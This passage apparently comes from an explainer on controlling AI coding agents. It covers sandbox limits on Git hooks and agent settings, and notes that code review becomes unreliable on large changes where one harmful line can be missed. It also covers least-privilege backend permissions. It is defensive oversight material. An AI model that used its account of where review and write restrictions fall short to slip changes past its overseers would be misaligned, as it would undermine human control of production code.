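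Some files can cause code to run before anyone starts the application. Git can run scripts called hooks when a developer commits code, and an agent's settings can start programs when a new session opens. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can enclose all of Claude Code, blocks changes to Git hooks and several such settings in the main project folder. Codex similarly makes the project's `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only. Anthropic still advises users to review every writable location after an unattended run. These write restrictions can't extend to ordinary source code, because the agent has to edit it.

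Review is then the main control over what reaches production, and its reliability depends partly on the size of the change. In Lu and colleagues' public benchmark, the median reference change added or deleted 411 lines across eight files. They excluded changes of 100 lines or fewer, so everyday changes are often smaller. Still, a reviewer could easily miss one harmful line among 411. Stripe has one engineer check the result and another review it, which helps if both read it carefully.

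Some outputs are much easier to review than others. Terraform can save a preview of the bucket change and later apply exactly that preview, so the developer can approve one new permission instead of trusting a script. The export code is harder to check completely. The company can limit the harm from a missed mistake by letting the backend add PDFs but not delete files, and by keeping database backups that the backend can't reach. But the backend still has to read customers' invoices, so a flaw in the new code could send one customer's invoice to another, even if the agent never had access to any invoices.
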